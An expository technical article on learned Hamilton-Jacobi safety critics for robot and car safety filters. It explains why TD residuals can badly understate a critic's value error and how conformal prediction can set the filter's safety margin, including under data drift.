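# Can a learned safety critic's own error estimates set its safety margin?

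## Safety critics, margins and conformal prediction

A safety critic is a learned function that scores a machine's state, or an action it could take, by how safe the future is from there. It predicts safety with a positive score and failure with a negative one. Engineers use safety critics in robots, cars and simulated agents whose main controller may run into danger while pursuing a goal. The critic is part of a safety filter, a rule that lets the main controller act while the score is high enough and overrides it otherwise. Because the critic learns from limited data and makes mistakes, the filter usually requires the score to exceed zero by some amount, called the safety margin.

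The margin's size is hard to choose because it must be large enough to prevent crashes but small enough to let the machine do its work. Some signals that might set the size come from the critic itself, such as how much its prediction changes from one moment to the next, or how much several separately trained copies of it disagree. Others come from running the machine and observing what happens, which takes time and can damage hardware. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one, works with either kind of signal, but the value of its guarantee depends on which kind is used.

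### What the critic learns

Take a car that drives toward a destination past a single obstacle. Write $l(y)$ for its present distance to failure: the gap in meters between the car in state $y$ and the obstacle, negative once the two overlap. This number alone does not make a critic. A car ten meters from the obstacle at walking pace is safe, and a car ten meters away at highway speed probably is not. The useful number is the smallest gap the car will ever have if it does its best from now on to stay clear:

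$$V(y) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ l(y_t)$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over policies (rules for choosing actions) and $y_t$ is the state $t$ steps later. A positive $V(y)$ means that some way of steering and braking avoids the obstacle forever, and a negative one means that the car will crash whatever it does.

The definition comes from Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability, a branch of control theory used to compute which states inevitably lead to failure. Its classical solvers use a grid over all the state variables, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit at six variables. This is far too few for a car that relies on camera images, so researchers learn $V$ from data instead. They often call the learned function an "HJ safety critic", as in *CrossSafe* (2026).

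Learning starts from a recursion. The worst gap over the whole future is either the gap now or the worst gap from the next state onward, whichever is smaller:

$$V(y) = \min\{\,l(y),\ \max_{u} V(y')\,\}$$

where $y'$ is the state that action $u$ leads to. Reinforcement learning, the training of controllers by trial and error, has a standard tool for recursions like this, called temporal-difference (TD) learning. It takes an observed step from $y$ to $y'$, computes the right-hand side with the current estimate of $V$, and nudges the estimate of $V(y)$ toward the result.

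The tool doesn't work here because the recursion has wrong solutions as well as the right one. Suppose the gap never falls below −5 meters. Then the function that equals −10 at every state satisfies the equation, since the smaller of $l(y)$ and −10 is always −10. Updates would not change a learner's estimate if it reached this function. The recursion is not a contraction, meaning that a round of updates need not bring two different estimates closer together.

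Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, repaired this with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The result is the discounted safety Bellman equation:

$$V(y) = (1-\gamma)\,l(y) + \gamma \min\{\,l(y),\ \max_{u} V(y')\,\}$$

Each full round of updates now multiplies the largest difference between two estimates by at most $\gamma$, so there is only one solution and exact updates converge to it. A neural network trained on samples only approximates those updates. Fisac and colleagues used this approach to learn safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. It is now a common starting point, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies it to cars.

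Discounting can make an unsafe state look safe. Suppose a car with neither brakes nor steering rolls toward an obstacle 20 meters away, at one meter per step, and comes to rest one meter inside it. The true value of its starting state is −1, but the discounted equation gives that state a weighted average of all the gaps along the way. With $\gamma = 0.98$, which Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) used for a simulated car in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, the average is about +3.1, so even a perfect solution of the equation scores the car as safe. The value is still +1.2 at $\gamma = 0.99$, and it is −0.8 at 0.999. Discounting can only raise the score, because it mixes in some of $l(y)$, which is never smaller than the worst gap to come.

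El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, similarly object that some earlier discounted formulations gained contraction by changing what the value means. Their version multiplies future distances by a factor that shrinks with time but stays positive, so discounting never changes their sign. Under the 2019 equation, zero on the critic's scale is not quite the edge of safety, so some margin is needed even without learning error.

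### The filter rule and its threshold

To judge actions, the critic takes an action as a second input. $Q(y,u)$ is the value of taking action $u$ now and acting as safely as possible afterward, and $V(y)$ is the largest $Q(y,u)$ over all actions. The filter chooses between two controllers. The task policy steers toward the destination and may not account for obstacles. Engineers train the backup policy together with the critic, with safety as its only goal, so it picks the action with the highest $Q$.

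At each step, the filter computes $Q$ for the action the task policy proposes. If $Q$ is at least a threshold $\varepsilon$, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action for that step.

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019) describes a control law that intervenes on a learning quadrotor only when the computed safety guarantees require a correction or new observations weaken confidence in those guarantees. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2021) trains the critic to make deliberately conservative estimates of safety and derives an upper bound on the likelihood of catastrophic failure at every training iteration. This conservatism is also a kind of margin, but it is built into the critic during training rather than set as a number in the filter.

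The filter's threshold has mostly been chosen by judgment. Huriot and colleagues note that earlier filters of this type come without formal guidance on how to choose it. For their own fixed-threshold baselines, they chose 0.1 in one simulated car task and 0.01 in another because those values best balanced safety against completing the task. In the first task, the critic's values ran from −7.5 to 27.5, so the threshold was about 0.3% of that range. A threshold chosen this way fits the conditions of the trials but isn't based on any measurement of the critic's error.

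The threshold is also the same in every state, although the critic's errors vary. The critic is likely to be least accurate in states that are rare in its training data, and if it was trained on ordinary driving, those include many of the states just before a crash. If errors near the obstacle often reach two meters, a threshold of 0.1 protects against few of them. A threshold of two meters would protect against more, but it would also make the car swerve on stretches where the critic is accurate to the centimeter.

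A safety critic's errors can be very large. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained critics to predict whether a humanoid robot under a given walking policy would later fall or collide with something. They then measured how often the critics scored states that preceded such an event as safe. A critic trained on the discounted one-step equation scored 49 to 60 percent of these states as safe in three simulated tasks, and 45 and 72 percent in two tasks on a real robot. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the one-step updates. Each update carries information about a fall back by only one step, so it reaches the estimates for states well before the fall late or never. Critics trained on longer stretches of each run scored 0.2 to 6.5 percent of these states as safe in simulation, but still 20 and 31 percent on the real robot.

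### TD residual, value error and failure

Sizing a margin from evidence means measuring errors, and "the critic's error" can refer to quite different things.

The cheapest is the TD residual. At time $t$ the car is in state $y_t$ and takes action $u_t$. One step later it knows its new state $y_{t+1}$, and can compare the old score with the right-hand side of the discounted equation:

$$\delta_t = Q_\theta(y_t,u_t) - \Big[(1-\gamma)\,l(y_t) + \gamma \min\{\,l(y_t),\ \max_{u} Q_\theta(y_{t+1},u)\,\}\Big]$$

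The subscript $\theta$ marks a learned function, and the part in square brackets is the target. If the gap is 12 meters, the critic's score for the chosen action is 4.0, the best score at the next state is 3.0, and $\gamma = 0.98$, then the target is 0.24 + 2.94 = 3.18 and the residual is 0.82. The earlier score was therefore 0.82 too high by the critic's later estimate. The expected residual at a given state and action is the Bellman error. The two are equal in a deterministic environment, but on a road with gusts and slippery patches, a single residual includes random variation as well as the critic's error.

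The car gets a residual at every step of normal driving, with almost no extra work. But the critic's own estimate appears on both sides of the formula, so its errors can nearly cancel. If the critic is 5 meters too optimistic at every state along a dangerous stretch, the score and the target are both inflated, and the residual is only $(1-0.98)\times 5 = 0.1$ meters. A margin of 0.1 meters would cover the residual but only a fiftieth of the real error.

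That real error is the value error, the gap between the critic's value and the true one. It can't be measured from a single step. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) measured it by rollout. They ran the backup policy forward from a state until it failed or reached a time limit, then worked the discounted equation backward along the recorded path. The result is the value that this backup policy achieves, which may be lower than what an ideal policy could achieve. The backup policy's value is more relevant to a filter, because that policy is the one that will take over.

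When a rollout reaches the time limit without failure, Tabbara and colleagues insert the critic's own value for the last state, so the measured "true" value still depends partly on the critic. This dependence shrinks as rollouts get longer: after 200 steps at $\gamma = 0.98$, the critic's value has a weight of under two percent. The discount is a bigger problem. At that setting, the runaway car above would crash and still receive a "true" value of +3.1. Chen and colleagues avoid this by recording the worst moment of each run without discounting, although they have to assume that a robot still upright at the end of a run would have stayed upright.

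A value error does not necessarily lead to a failure, which here means that the car hits the obstacle. If the critic's score is 1 and the true value is 8, the car brakes unnecessarily. If the score is +0.1 and the true value is −0.1, the error is tiny but the car crashes. In Chen and colleagues' collision task, the one-step critic had a mean squared value error of 0.18, only slightly worse than the 0.14 of a critic trained directly on complete outcomes. Yet the one-step critic scored 60 percent of the doomed states as safe, compared with 2 percent for the other critic.

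| Quantity | What it compares | When the car knows it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD residual | The critic's value now, and a target containing the critic's own next value | One step later | Almost none |
| Value error | The critic's value, and the outcome of a rollout | When the rollout ends | One rollout per state, some ending in a crash |
| Failure | Nothing; it happens or it does not | On impact | A crash, real or simulated, for each one counted |

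Failure data is also limited because a working filter makes failures rare, and whenever the filter steps in, nobody learns whether the task policy would have crashed. Every entry in the table depends on the distance $l(y)$, which Huriot and colleagues took from the simulator. Other systems train a classifier to recognize failure from images. If that classifier misses an obstacle, neither the residuals nor the rollout values will show the error.

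### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction goes back to work by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998. The commonly used variant, split conformal prediction, trains the model on one set of data and measures its errors on another. It applies to the car and to value errors as follows.

1. Train the critic and freeze it.
2. Collect $n$ fresh states that played no part in training, each from a separate drive. This is the calibration set.
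3. From each one, roll out the backup policy and record by how much the critic overestimated safety. An underestimate counts as zero, since it endangers nobody.
4. Choose a miscoverage rate $\alpha$, the share of cases in which the bound may fail.
5. Sort the $n$ errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it $q$.
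6. On the road, let the task policy act only if the predicted value of the next state exceeds $q$.

The safety margin is $q$. With 19 held-out errors and $\alpha = 0.1$, $q$ is the 18th smallest error, because $(19 + 1) \times 0.9 = 18$.

This works because the error at the new state, if it arose in the same way as the 19 old ones, is equally likely to take any rank among all 20, from smallest to largest. It exceeds the 18th smallest of the old errors only if it ranks 19th or 20th. The chance of that is 2 in 20, which is $\alpha$, and ties can only lower it. The result doesn't depend on how good the critic is or on the shape of the error distribution, and it is as exact for 19 samples as for 19,000.

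The errors used for calibration must come from held-out data. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain why in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. A model tends to overfit its training data, so errors measured there are too small, and a new error would rank among the largest far more often than by chance.

The guarantee also does not limit how far an error can exceed the margin. If the 18th smallest error is 2.3 meters, the margin is 2.3 meters whether the 19th is 2.4 meters or 24 meters.

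The conformal guarantee applies to whatever quantity was used for calibration. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, stress that the method turns any heuristic measure of uncertainty into a valid bound, although a useless measure gives bounds too wide to help. An engineer could therefore skip the rollouts and calibrate on TD residuals. The theorem would still hold, but it would bound the next TD residual rather than the critic's actual error. For the critic that is 5 meters too optimistic everywhere, the resulting margin would be 0.1 meters.

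The condition behind the rank argument is exchangeability: shuffling the calibration cases and the new case together must leave their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it, and so do some dependent ones, such as cards dealt from a shuffled deck. Consecutive moments of a single drive do not, because each state grows out of the one before and their order carries information. That is why Tabbara and colleagues draw only one random state from each calibration drive. They also concede a gap that remains. Their calibration drives used a filter with no margin, the deployed filter has one, and the two may lead the car into different states. (Adaptive conformal inference, an online variant that widens the bound after a miss and narrows it after a success, does without exchangeability and promises only a long-run average.)

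### What "90 percent" averages over

The probability in the guarantee is marginal, meaning it averages over the draws of the calibration set and the new state. Each average can hide something a driver would want to know.

An engineer calibrates once and uses the resulting margin on every later drive, so if the calibration set happens to contain few large errors, the margin is too small for all of those drives. For independent data without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage varies across calibration sets of $n$ samples according to a Beta distribution with parameters $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ and $\alpha(n+1)$. For 19 samples and $\alpha = 0.1$, the mean coverage is 0.90 with a standard deviation of about 0.065, and there is an 8 percent chance that the true coverage is below 0.80. With 999 samples, the standard deviation falls to about 0.01. More calibration data do not improve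 the marginal guarantee, but they make it much more likely that the coverage of a particular margin is close to $1-\alpha$.

Coverage is averaged over states, and more data do not change that. Suppose the car spends 95 percent of its time on open road, where the critic is accurate, and 5 percent close to the obstacle, where its error always exceeds the margin. Coverage is then 95 percent, better than the 90 percent the engineer asked for, but the bound fails whenever the car is close to the obstacle. This is an especially serious concern for safety filters, because the margin changes the car's behavior only when the predicted value is close to the threshold. Calibrating separately on states near the obstacle would help, but it requires collecting enough of them.

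### From one step to a whole drive

The guarantee so far covers only one new state, but a drive contains many. In Huriot and colleagues' simulations of a simple car, a run took about 600 steps. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the bound may fail on 60 of them on average. Most of these failures will be harmless, since overestimating safety on an empty road does not lead to a collision, but the per-step guarantee does not ensure this.

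Suppose instead that the engineer wants the bound to hold at all 600 steps of a drive with probability at least 0.95. Multiplying the success probabilities of the steps would require them to be independent, which they are not. The union bound needs no such assumption. It says that the chance of at least one miss is no larger than the sum of the chances of a miss at each step. (The chances need not be equal. If the calibration states come from random moments of equally long drives, $\alpha$ bounds the average chance, and the sum is 600 times the average.) To keep the sum at 0.05, each step may use

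$$\alpha = \frac{0.05}{600} = \frac{1}{12{,}000}$$

The list has only $n$ errors, so the margin is finite only if the position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ is at most $n$, which requires $(n+1)\alpha \ge 1$. With fewer samples, the margin is infinite and the backup policy drives the whole way. For $\alpha = 1/12{,}000$, the calibration set needs at least 11,999 errors. At that minimum size, $k$ is also 11,999, so the margin equals the worst overestimate in the set.

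With one state per drive, this requires 11,999 drives, each followed by a rollout in which the backup policy may crash. That is feasible in a simulator, if the engineer trusts it, but not with a real car. One unusually large error also sets the margin for every state, so the margin may be so wide that the car hardly moves toward its destination. The 95 percent refers only to the value bound. Whether a drive in which the bound holds is also free of crashes depends on what the measured value means. The runaway car, with its value of +3.1, shows that a discounted value above zero does not prove safety.

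Calibrating on complete drives needs far less data. Tabbara and colleagues add a second stage of this kind, in which each drive with the finished filter yields a single number, the smallest distance to failure at any moment in the drive. The exchangeable units are now drives rather than steps, so dependence between steps within a drive no longer matters. For a total risk of 0.05, 19 drives are enough for a finite bound, because the chance that the 20th drive comes closer to failure than all of the other 19 is at most 1 in 20. If the smallest distance across those 19 drives is positive, the next drive will avoid the obstacle with probability at least 0.95, averaged over the draw of the calibration drives. This certificate is based on real outcomes and does not depend on the critic's accuracy. But it only evaluates a filter whose margin the engineer has already fixed. If the result is poor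 and the engineer changes the margin, the car will drive differently, and the old drives can't be used to calibrate the new filter.

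## Low Bellman error with high value error: a test on simulated robots

The argument against TD residuals so far relies on an invented critic that is 5 meters too optimistic everywhere. We can only tell whether ordinary training produces critics like that where the true values are known. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) measured both Bellman error and value error on simulated robots.

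Their critics predict reward rather than safety. The value $Q^\pi(y,u)$ is the expected sum of all future rewards when the robot takes action $u$ in state $y$ and then follows a fixed policy $\pi$, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. Such values obey the ordinary Bellman equation, where $r$ is the reward for the present step and $u'$ is the action that the policy picks in the next state $y'$:

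$$Q^\pi(y,u) = r(y,u) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(y',u')\big]$$

### How errors of the same sign cancel

Write the learned critic as $Q_\theta = Q^\pi + \Delta$, so that $\Delta$ is the value error. The Bellman error $B$ is the gap between the two sides of the equation when the learned critic stands on both:

$$B(y,u) = Q_\theta(y,u) - r(y,u) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q_\theta(y',u')\big]$$

Now put $Q^\pi + \Delta$ in place of $Q_\theta$. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, so they drop out together with the reward, and only the errors remain:

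$$B(y,u) = \Delta(y,u) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(y',u')\big]$$

The Bellman error is the current value error minus $\gamma$ times the expected value error one step later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a critic that is 1 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of 0.01. If a critic is instead 1 too high or 1 too low at random, its Bellman error is 0.01 in size when two consecutive errors have the same sign and 1.99 when they have opposite signs. Each case occurs half the time, so the average size is 1. Both critics are wrong by the same amount in every state, but their average Bellman errors differ by a factor of 100. A critic with a constant offset would have to be wrong by 100 to have an average Bellman error of 1.

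Neural networks are prone to the constant kind of error because they give similar outputs for similar inputs, and a robot's state changes little from one step to the next.

Repeating the substitution at every later step turns the identity around. The value error at a state equals the expected sum of all Bellman errors from there on, each discounted by how far ahead it lies. This yields limits in both directions:

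$$\frac{\max |B|}{1+\gamma} \;\le\; \max |\Delta| \;\le\; \frac{\max |B|}{1-\gamma}$$

The same limits apply to averages over complete runs of the policy. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an average Bellman error of 1 allows an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. The value error is 100 when it is the same in every state, and about 0.5 when the robot alternates between two states with errors of opposite sign.

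The limits on averages hold if every step of a complete run counts equally, which is how Fujimoto and colleagues computed their averages in the single-run experiment below. Their theorem instead gives later steps less weight, and with those weights the upper limit can fail. For example, if the only Bellman error in a run comes 500 steps after the start, the weighted average value error is 501 times the weighted average Bellman error, which exceeds the upper limit of 100.

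### Zero Bellman error from a missing transition

Cancellation occurs even when the data cover every state. With gaps in the data, the Bellman error can vanish altogether. Fujimoto and colleagues show this with two states. The only action in state A leads to state B, and all rewards are zero, so all true values are zero as well. The dataset contains the step from A to B but nothing about what happens after B. A critic that assigns A the value $C$ and B the value $C/\gamma$ then has a Bellman error of

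$$C - \gamma \cdot \frac{C}{\gamma} = 0$$

on all the data there is, while its value error at A is $C$, which can be any number. The reverse is just as easy. If the critic assigns A the correct value of 0 and B the value $-C/\gamma$, the Bellman error is $C$ and the value error at A is zero.

A critic can have zero Bellman error on the data and a large value error whenever the policy would reach a state and action that the data lack. For a car, the missing steps are likely to be the last ones before a collision, because a human test driver or a working safety filter brakes before they happen. The data then don't constrain the critic's values for those steps, and errors in those values spread to the states leading up to them without raising the Bellman error on the data.

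### Five robots and three ways of training

The robots, from the physics simulator MuJoCo, are HalfCheetah (a flat two-legged runner), Hopper (one leg), Walker2d (two legs), Ant (four legs) and Humanoid. For each, Fujimoto and colleagues trained an expert controller for 3 million steps and froze it. The critic's task was to predict this controller's discounted reward at $\gamma = 0.99$.

They collected training sets of 1 million steps. One set came from the expert and is on-policy, meaning that the policy that generated the data is the one the critic evaluates. The others came from noisier versions of the expert and are off-policy. At noise level 0.1, the robot took a completely random action 10 percent of the time and otherwise took the expert's action plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise levels went up to 0.5.

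Three methods trained critics on these data:

- Bellman residual minimization (BRM) adjusts the critic to make the squared residuals as small as possible. It may change both the score of the present state and the score of the next one.
- Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) computes the target with a slowly updated copy of the critic and changes only the score of the present state.
- Monte Carlo training ignores the Bellman equation and fits the critic to the rewards that followed each state.

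The usual update for a safety critic, which moves the estimate toward a target, resembles FQE.

Both the simulator and the expert are deterministic, so the TD residual equals the Bellman error exactly and random variation cannot explain any mismatch. To get the true values, Fujimoto and colleagues took 1,000 held-out steps from each test set. For each one, they reset the simulator to that state and action, ran the expert for 1,000 steps and added up the rewards.

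These are the results for HalfCheetah. The Bellman error is a mean square, and the value error is the average absolute error divided by the average true value, which was about 1,382.

| Training data | BRM: Bellman error | BRM: value error | FQE: Bellman error | FQE: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| Noise 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1375.71 | 0.13 |
| Noise 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 2441.75 | 0.12 |
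| Noise 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 1219.08 | 0.18 |
| Noise 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 244.47 | 0.21 |
| Noise 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |

As noise rose from 0.1 to 0.5, BRM's Bellman error fell from 2.02 to 0.09 while its value error rose from 0.36 to 0.50. At noise 0.1, FQE's Bellman error was almost 700 times BRM's, but its value error was about a third of BRM's. FQE also had the higher Bellman error and the lower value error on the other robots, and this held in all 25 combinations of robot and noise level. FQE's smallest off-policy Bellman error, 17.56, was more than three times BRM's largest, 5.36.

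BRM does so badly because of the missing-transition problem. With the added noise, the expert's exact action almost never appears in the data, yet every target contains the critic's score for that action in the next state. BRM can set those scores to whatever makes the residuals vanish. On HalfCheetah at noise 0.5, its typical residual was 0.3 and its average value error was about 690, both in units of reward. The error was thus more than 2,000 times the residual, above the limit of 100 that applies only when the data cover what the policy would do.

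The FQE columns matter more for safety margins, and they are not reassuring either. FQE's typical residual was about 37 at noise 0.1, while its average value error was about 180. At noise 0.5, the residual fell to 12 and the value error rose to about 350. A margin equal to the typical residual would have covered a fifth of the average error at the lower noise level and a thirtieth at the higher one. Between the same noise levels, the residual also fell while the value error rose on Ant and Walker2d, but both rose on Hopper and Humanoid.

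Two of the FQE entries for HalfCheetah, at noise 0.1 and 0.2, understate the method's error. Training diverged in several of the ten repetitions, and Fujimoto and colleagues left those runs out. They argue that this does not matter for their purpose, which was to show that the mismatch exists rather than to rank the two methods. This is fair, but the value error of 0.13 covers only the runs that did not diverge.

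The off-policy results reflect both gaps in the data and cancellation between errors. To isolate cancellation, Fujimoto and colleagues trained critics on one complete run of the expert, with every relevant step in the data, and compared the average absolute errors on that run. On HalfCheetah, BRM had a Bellman error of 0.41 and a value error of 23.39, a ratio of 57. FQE had errors of 0.76 and 8.89, a ratio of 12. Monte Carlo training had the largest Bellman error, 2.76, and the smallest value error, 2.75. On Hopper, BRM's ratio was 77, close to the theoretical maximum. The BRM and FQE critics' estimates stayed too high or too low for long stretches of the run, and value errors that persist in this way cancel in the Bellman error.

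### Where the two errors agree

The identity also implies that driving the residuals to zero drives the value error to zero, if the residuals come from the policy under evaluation and cover everything it does. BRM trained on a million on-policy steps had value errors of at most 16 percent on all five robots.

Within one training method, on-policy residuals also separate better critics from worse ones. Fujimoto and colleagues trained 60 critics per robot and method on data with different amounts of noise, tested them on the expert's own runs and correlated Bellman error with value error. For BRM, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.99. For FQE, they ranged from 0.72 to 0.81 on four robots, but the correlation on Humanoid was only 0.11, even without the 30 percent of critics with the highest Bellman errors. Critics trained by the same method tend to share a pattern of bias, so a larger residual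 usually goes with a larger value error.

On test data with noise 0.1, the relationship no longer held. BRM's correlations were negative on all five robots, between −0.46 and −0.83. FQE's ranged from −0.90 on Walker2d to 0.85 on Hopper.

A safety filter is closer to the off-policy case. Its critic should predict what happens if the backup policy takes over, but in normal driving the task policy chooses most of the actions, so the logged residuals come from the wrong policy. The favorable correlations are also based on each critic's averages. They would help an engineer pick the better of two critics, but a margin has to be large enough in a particular state, and an engineer can't determine that from an average over a run.

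### Replies and later tests

The most direct reply is *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, by Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023). They argue that researchers gave up on Bellman errors too early, partly because they had estimated the errors badly. In a random environment, the average squared TD residual equals the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the target, which differs from critic to critic. Zitovsky and colleagues remove this variance by training a second network to predict the average target. They used the corrected estimate to choose among 100 critics for each of three Atari games and 50 for a fourth, Pong. The chosen policies scored 65 to 95 percent on a scale from the five worst available policies to the five best, while those chosen by raw TD residuals scored 47 to 87 percent.

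This shows that Bellman errors can be useful for purposes other than setting a safety margin. Zitovsky and colleagues judged a critic by how well the robot or game player performs when it follows the critic's preferences. That performance depends on the order of the critic's scores, not their level, so a critic that is 5 meters too optimistic everywhere would pass the test perfectly. Poor estimation of Bellman errors can't explain the earlier results, because they came from a deterministic simulator, where the variance is zero.

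Their guarantee for value error also depends on coverage. If every state-action pair makes up at least a share $\psi$ of the data, the root-mean-square value error is at most the root-mean-square Bellman error divided by $\sqrt{\psi}\,(1-\gamma)$. If the rarest pair makes up one ten-thousandth of the data and $\gamma = 0.99$, the divisor is 0.0001, so a Bellman error of 0.01 allows a value error as high as 100. The guarantee is weakest when dangerous states are rare, which is how a safety filter is meant to keep them. Zitovsky and colleagues add that the method needs some candidates with low Bellman error. When the choice was limited to high-error critics on a small test problem, the one with the lowest Bellman error earned a return of 0.185, while the best available earned 0.953.

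*Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark on the simulated robot Hopper. Its candidate critics come from versions of the simulator with altered physics, and their true values come from rollouts. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) used this benchmark and 220 further settings on four MuJoCo robots to compare five ways of choosing a critic from held-out data. Choosing the critic with the lowest squared TD residual did worst in all four groups of tests. In the main Hopper group, the critics chosen this way misjudged the policy's value by 6.75 on average, compared with 1.78 for those chosen by the best method.

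Van der Laan and colleagues object to squared residuals because of the variance term, not because of cancellation, and their results do not separate the two causes. Their method also uses only TD residuals and the candidates' scores. It multiplies each residual by the difference between two candidates at that state, averages the products, and only then drops the sign. If one candidate is close to the truth, its difference from a bad candidate is roughly the bad candidate's value error, so the average captures small residuals that correlate with that error. Residuals therefore do contain information about value error, but extracting it requires many states and at least one good critic for comparison, and a car that has just computed a single residual has neither.

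Other experiments show that the gap grows with the length of a task. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) used a simulated combination lock with up to 4,096 states in a row. The right action moves the agent one step forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. They trained some critics on one-step targets and others on targets spanning 64 steps. The two groups had similar TD residuals, but the one-step critics' estimates were much further from the true values, and their errors grew with distance from the goal.

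*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that, without discounting, the value error at the start of a deterministic chain is exactly the sum of the residuals along it. If the residuals are random and nearly independent, much of the sum cancels and the error grows with the square root of the chain's length. For residuals of a fixed size, going from 512 to 4,096 states should then raise the error by a factor of 2.8. In the paper's version of the combination lock, the one-step critic's error grew about a thousandfold. Either the residuals grew or they stopped canceling, so the random model is too optimistic.

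The same identity applies to a second network that is trained, also by temporal differences, to predict the critic's error and so set the margin. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) points out that such a network estimates the Bellman residual, not the prediction error, and that even a perfect estimate of the residual at a state need not determine the error there.

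### The same algebra for a safety critic

All of these experiments concern sums of rewards. A safety critic estimates the worst moment instead of a sum, so the identity does not carry over unchanged. The derivation below starts from the discounted safety Bellman equation and does not come from any of these papers.

Suppose the critic is too high by $c$ for every state and action. Let $m$ be the correct score of the best action in the next state. The critic's target is then

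$$(1-\gamma)\,l(y) + \gamma \min\{\,l(y),\ m + c\,\}$$

while the correct target has $m$ in place of $m + c$. How much of the offset reaches the target depends on which term is smaller.

If danger lies ahead, so that $l(y)$ is at least $m + c$, the minimum is the next state's score. The target is then too high by $\gamma c$, and the residual is $c - \gamma c = (1-\gamma)c$. If the present state is the worst one, so that $l(y)$ is at most $m$, the minimum is $l(y)$. The offset then doesn't affect the target, and the residual is the full $c$. When $l(y)$ is between $m$ and $m + c$, the residual is between these two values. With $c = 1$ meter and $\gamma = 0.99$, the residual is 0.01 meters in the first case and 1 meter in the second.

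If the runaway car's critic is one meter too optimistic throughout, the residual stays at 0.01 meters for the entire approach and jumps to 1 meter only when the car is inside the obstacle. A filter that sets its margin from the latest residual would therefore have almost no margin until after the collision.

An offset can be easier to detect in a safety critic than in a reward critic. Once a car has passed an obstacle and is driving away, the gap only grows, so the current gap is always the smallest one from then on. The full offset therefore appears in the residuals even on an uneventful drive, and an engineer would find it by looking at the largest residual in the log. This works only if the critic's error is the same as the car approaches and as it leaves. A critic trained mostly on safe driving could be accurate as the car leaves but overestimate safety as it approaches.

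Such an error can build up out of small residuals. Let the runaway car's critic be exactly right once the car is at rest, with a residual of 0.05 meters at each of the 21 steps before that. The errors add up backward from the crash, and at the starting point the critic is too high by

$$0.05 \times (1 + 0.99 + \dots + 0.99^{20}) \approx 0.95 \text{ meters}$$

which is 19 times the residual at any step.

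The limit on the largest error does carry over, because the discounted safety equation is a contraction. The largest value error is at most the largest residual divided by $1-\gamma$. In this example, an engineer could therefore multiply the largest residual by 100 to get a valid margin of 5 meters. But that residual must be the largest over all states and actions, including those the car has never encountered. The margin would also account only for error in the discounted value, which is positive at this car's starting point even though the car will crash.

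Even this limit assumes that the distance $l$ is correct. Suppose the car computes it with a learned function $\hat l$ that overlooks a glass barrier 20 meters ahead and reports 50 meters of free space in every state. A critic that outputs 50 everywhere solves the equation exactly:

$$(1-\gamma)\cdot 50 + \gamma \min\{50,\ 50\} = 50$$

Every residual is zero, so 100 times the largest residual is also zero. If the car ends up one meter inside the barrier, the true worst gap is −1 and the critic was wrong by 51 meters. More driving could expose the error in the missing-transition case, but not here, because the residual stays zero even during the collision. Finding this error requires recording collisions with a sensor that does not depend on $\hat l$.

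## Conformal prediction when the data drift

A margin can also fail when the engineer has measured the right errors. Suppose the engineer records value errors by rollout on a dry test track, and the car then drives in rain. If the critic is less accurate on wet roads, a new error is more likely to rank among the largest than on the dry track, so the rank argument behind split conformal prediction no longer holds. How much of the guarantee remains depends on what the engineer knows about the change and whether the critic's true errors become known as the car drives.

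### Reweighting the calibration errors

The easiest change to correct is covariate shift. The car meets the same kinds of states in different proportions, but in any given state the critic's error has the same distribution as before. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed that conformal prediction then keeps its full guarantee if each calibration error counts in proportion to the likelihood ratio

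$$w(y) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ is the density of states in the calibration data and $p_{\text{new}}$ is their density on the road. The margin is the smallest $q$ for which

$$\sum_{i:\ e_i \le q} w(y_i) \ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\Big[\,w(y_{n+1}) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(y_i)\Big]$$

where $e_i$ is the error at calibration state $y_i$, and $y_{n+1}$ is the new state. The new state's weight appears only on the right because its error is still unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. With equal weights, this is the ordinary split conformal rule.

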